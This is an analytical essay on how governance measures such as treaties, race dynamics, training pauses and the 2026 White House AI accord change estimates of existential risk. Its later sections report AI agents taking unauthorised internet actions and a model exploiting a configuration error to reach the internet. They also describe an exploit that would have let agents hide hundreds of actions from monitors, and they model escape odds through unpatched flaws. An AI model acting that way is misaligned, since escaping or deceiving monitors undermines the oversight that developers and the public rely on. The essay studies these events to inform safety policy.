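In the constant-risk model, a pessimist values work to reduce risk more than an optimist does only if doubling the risk more than doubles the percentage points removed. A regime that held this century's existential risk to 1% would meet that condition. It would be worth 0.5v to someone who puts the baseline risk at 2% and 0.95v to someone who puts it at 20%.

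A ceiling on risk is hard to enforce, partly because enforcing it requires knowing the risk. Engineers can calculate a reactor's risk from component failures, but the calculation omits any failures they did not imagine, and a ceiling does not limit the risk from those. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that an AI system causes a catastrophe accurately enough to hold its developer to a numerical limit.

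Airlines offer an imperfect comparison. IATA reports 0.72 accidents per million flights for its members in 2025 and 3.09 for other airlines. Every member eligible for IATA's operational safety audit is on the audit's register. Safer airlines may be more likely to join IATA, but if the audit explained the whole gap, extending it to all airlines would remove 77% of the other airlines' accidents.

### Ord's estimate for great-power war

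Some governance work acts on conditions that make many catastrophes more likely. In the 2020 interview, Ord called these conditions risk factors and gave war between great powers as his main example. He estimated that ruling out such a war for the next century would cut existential risk by something like a tenth. Since he put total existential risk at one in six, that is a reduction of one in 60, or 1.67 percentage points, which he rounded to "something like a percentage point".

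Ord used his own baseline, but a reader with a different one needs a rule for applying the estimate to it.

| Rule | Points removed at 2% | At one in six | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Proportional cut | 0.2 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Same step in log-odds | 0.23 | 1.67 | 3.1 |

Under the fixed rule, the optimistic reader would have to believe that great-power war accounts for five sixths of all existential risk, or half using Ord's rounded figure of one percentage point. The proportional rule is more natural because Ord started with war's share of total risk and multiplied it by his baseline to get percentage points. He also expected peace to increase international cooperation and reduce weapons building, which both affect several other dangers, and this too suggests a multiplier.

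The tenth is still an average over Ord's mix of risks. Suppose, with invented figures, that ending great-power war would remove 5% of the risk from AI and 17.5% of every other risk. Ord puts AI at 10 points and everything else at about 6.7, so the total would fall by a tenth. For a reader who puts total risk at 50%, with 45 points from AI, the cut would be 3.1 points, not the 5 that a flat tenth would give. For a reader who puts it at 2%, with half a point from AI, the cut would be 0.29 points, not 0.2.

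No policy has the effect of Ord's button. If the extra danger is proportional to the chance of war, diplomacy that removes a twentieth of that chance would cut existential risk by 0.08 percentage points on his estimates. Rivalry and arms building may add to the danger even when no war breaks out, and diplomacy might affect them more or less than it affects the chance of war.

Ord also warned that risk factors overlap, so their contributions don't add up to the total. He guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. Like great-power war, it strains international cooperation, so solving it would reduce risk by less if great-power war had already been eliminated. Estimates for two governance programmes can't simply be added together if both work by improving cooperation.

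Treaties can lower such risks, but they are too few and too different to compare the way medicine compares treatments. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons worldwide, had four employees when *The Precipice* was published, so its record would be little guide to how a well-funded treaty would perform. Treaties can also backfire. An earlier ban inspired Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War, on the reasoning that weapons worth outlawing must be effective. Describing a treaty's effect as a fixed or proportional cut leaves out the possibility that it raises the risk.

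A treaty without enforcement may have its smallest effect on the most dangerous state. Suppose nine states each contribute 0.1 percentage points of risk and a tenth contributes 2. If the treaty halves the risk from the nine and the tenth ignores it, total risk falls by 0.45 points. A pessimist who puts the tenth state's risk at 20 points should expect the same 0.45-point reduction. An enforced ceiling would do the opposite, reducing only the tenth state's risk.

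### When developers race

Competition between AI developers is a risk factor that governance could change directly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

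Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which happens at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then

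1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en.

This formula has the same form as 1 − 1/R, the chance that an epidemic takes off, with en/μ in place of R. Halving the enmity therefore doubles the chance of a safe outcome, up to a maximum of 100%. The table sets μ and the initial enmity to 1.

| Teams | Risk | Risk after two teams merge | Risk after enmity halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 80% |
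| 5 | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A merger between two teams cuts the risk by one percentage point when there are ten teams and by 50 points when there are two. Someone who thinks the risk is high because many teams are competing should therefore expect less from a single merger than an optimist who thinks there are only a few serious competitors. Each merger reduces the risk by more than the one before, as with successive measures against an epidemic.

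Reducing the number of teams can raise the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 72% to 56% when μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 1, but raises it from 1.3% to 3% when μ is 5.

In the model, information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, and risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements depend on. Lower enmity reduces risk in every version of the model, so it is the safest of these targets for governance.

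The model's percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or the enmity between real companies. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it chooses to. A pessimist who thinks no known method would make a very powerful system safe should expect some risk to remain even if a single careful team had no competitors.

### The pauses and the accord of 2026

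In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for good results) after AI agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

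OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

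Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

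A pause directly reduces only dangers that persist throughout an activity, such as training, and not those that come from a one-time change. If agents might escape at any moment during training, stopping for 11 days removes about 3% of that company's yearly exposure, a small proportional cut. If the danger comes from building a more capable system, a delay from November to January only postpones it.

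A postponement still helps if people use the time well. Suppose a company would otherwise complete three years of safety work before building a dangerous system, so six more weeks add about 4%. If the difficulty of making the system safe is equally likely to fall anywhere across four orders of magnitude of effort, each doubling of effort cuts risk by 7.5 percentage points. The extra six weeks then cut it by about 0.4 points at any baseline within that range. This is a fixed cut, but it depends on an invented amount of work and a crude model of difficulty.

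One company's pause may also help a less careful rival. Suppose company A has a 60% chance of reaching a dangerous capability first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does, and company B has the other 40%, with a 20% risk. The total risk is 14%. A pause that lowers A's risk to 8% but also lowers its chance of being first to 50% leaves the total at 14%. If both companies paused, cut their risks by a fifth and kept the same chances of being first, the total would fall to 11.2%. Amodei described American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could affect which is first.

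Repairs made during a pause close particular routes of escape, and their value depends on how many routes remain. If a system has twenty flaws, and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each one and needs only one to escape, fixing ten flaws lowers the chance of escape from 88% to 65%, while fixing eighteen lowers it to 19%. Anthropic's count of more than 18,000 repaired vulnerabilities is therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of how many are still open.

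The White House accord has a wider scope. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it fits on one page and that President Trump called the approach "self-policing".

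At a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed the AI accord agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards could put a ceiling on risk, which would reduce it most at the laxest company. But the signatories write the standards themselves, and developers that have not signed can ignore them.

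The four layers could produce a proportional cut if they failed independently. If each missed half of the dangerous failures, only one in sixteen would get through. But the auditor and the board depend largely on what the company's monitoring detects. If a fifth of all failures escape every layer because monitoring misses them, and the layers still act independently on the rest, a quarter get through in total. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness of this sort, an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The discovery also supports outside review, which can address a shared weakness that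 more internal checks of the same kind might miss.

Nobody has measured how much the pauses or the accord changed existential risk, but evaluators could test an intermediate outcome by running the same escape attempts at several companies before and after the companies adopt the same controls. If the companies started with different escape rates, the results would help show whether the controls cut escapes by a fixed amount or by a proportion.

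For now, estimates of a governance measure's effect should apply a proportional reduction only to the risk that the measure can reach. Suppose a rule removes a tenth of that risk. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% and thinks governance can reach all of it should expect a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 50% but thinks governance can reach only 10 points should expect a reduction of one point, not five. This correction grows with the baseline, because common reasons for a very high estimate, such as a flaw that defeats every safeguard or a developer that won't sign an agreement, also limit what a rule can do. The main exception is an enforced ceiling, which AI developers do not yet face.
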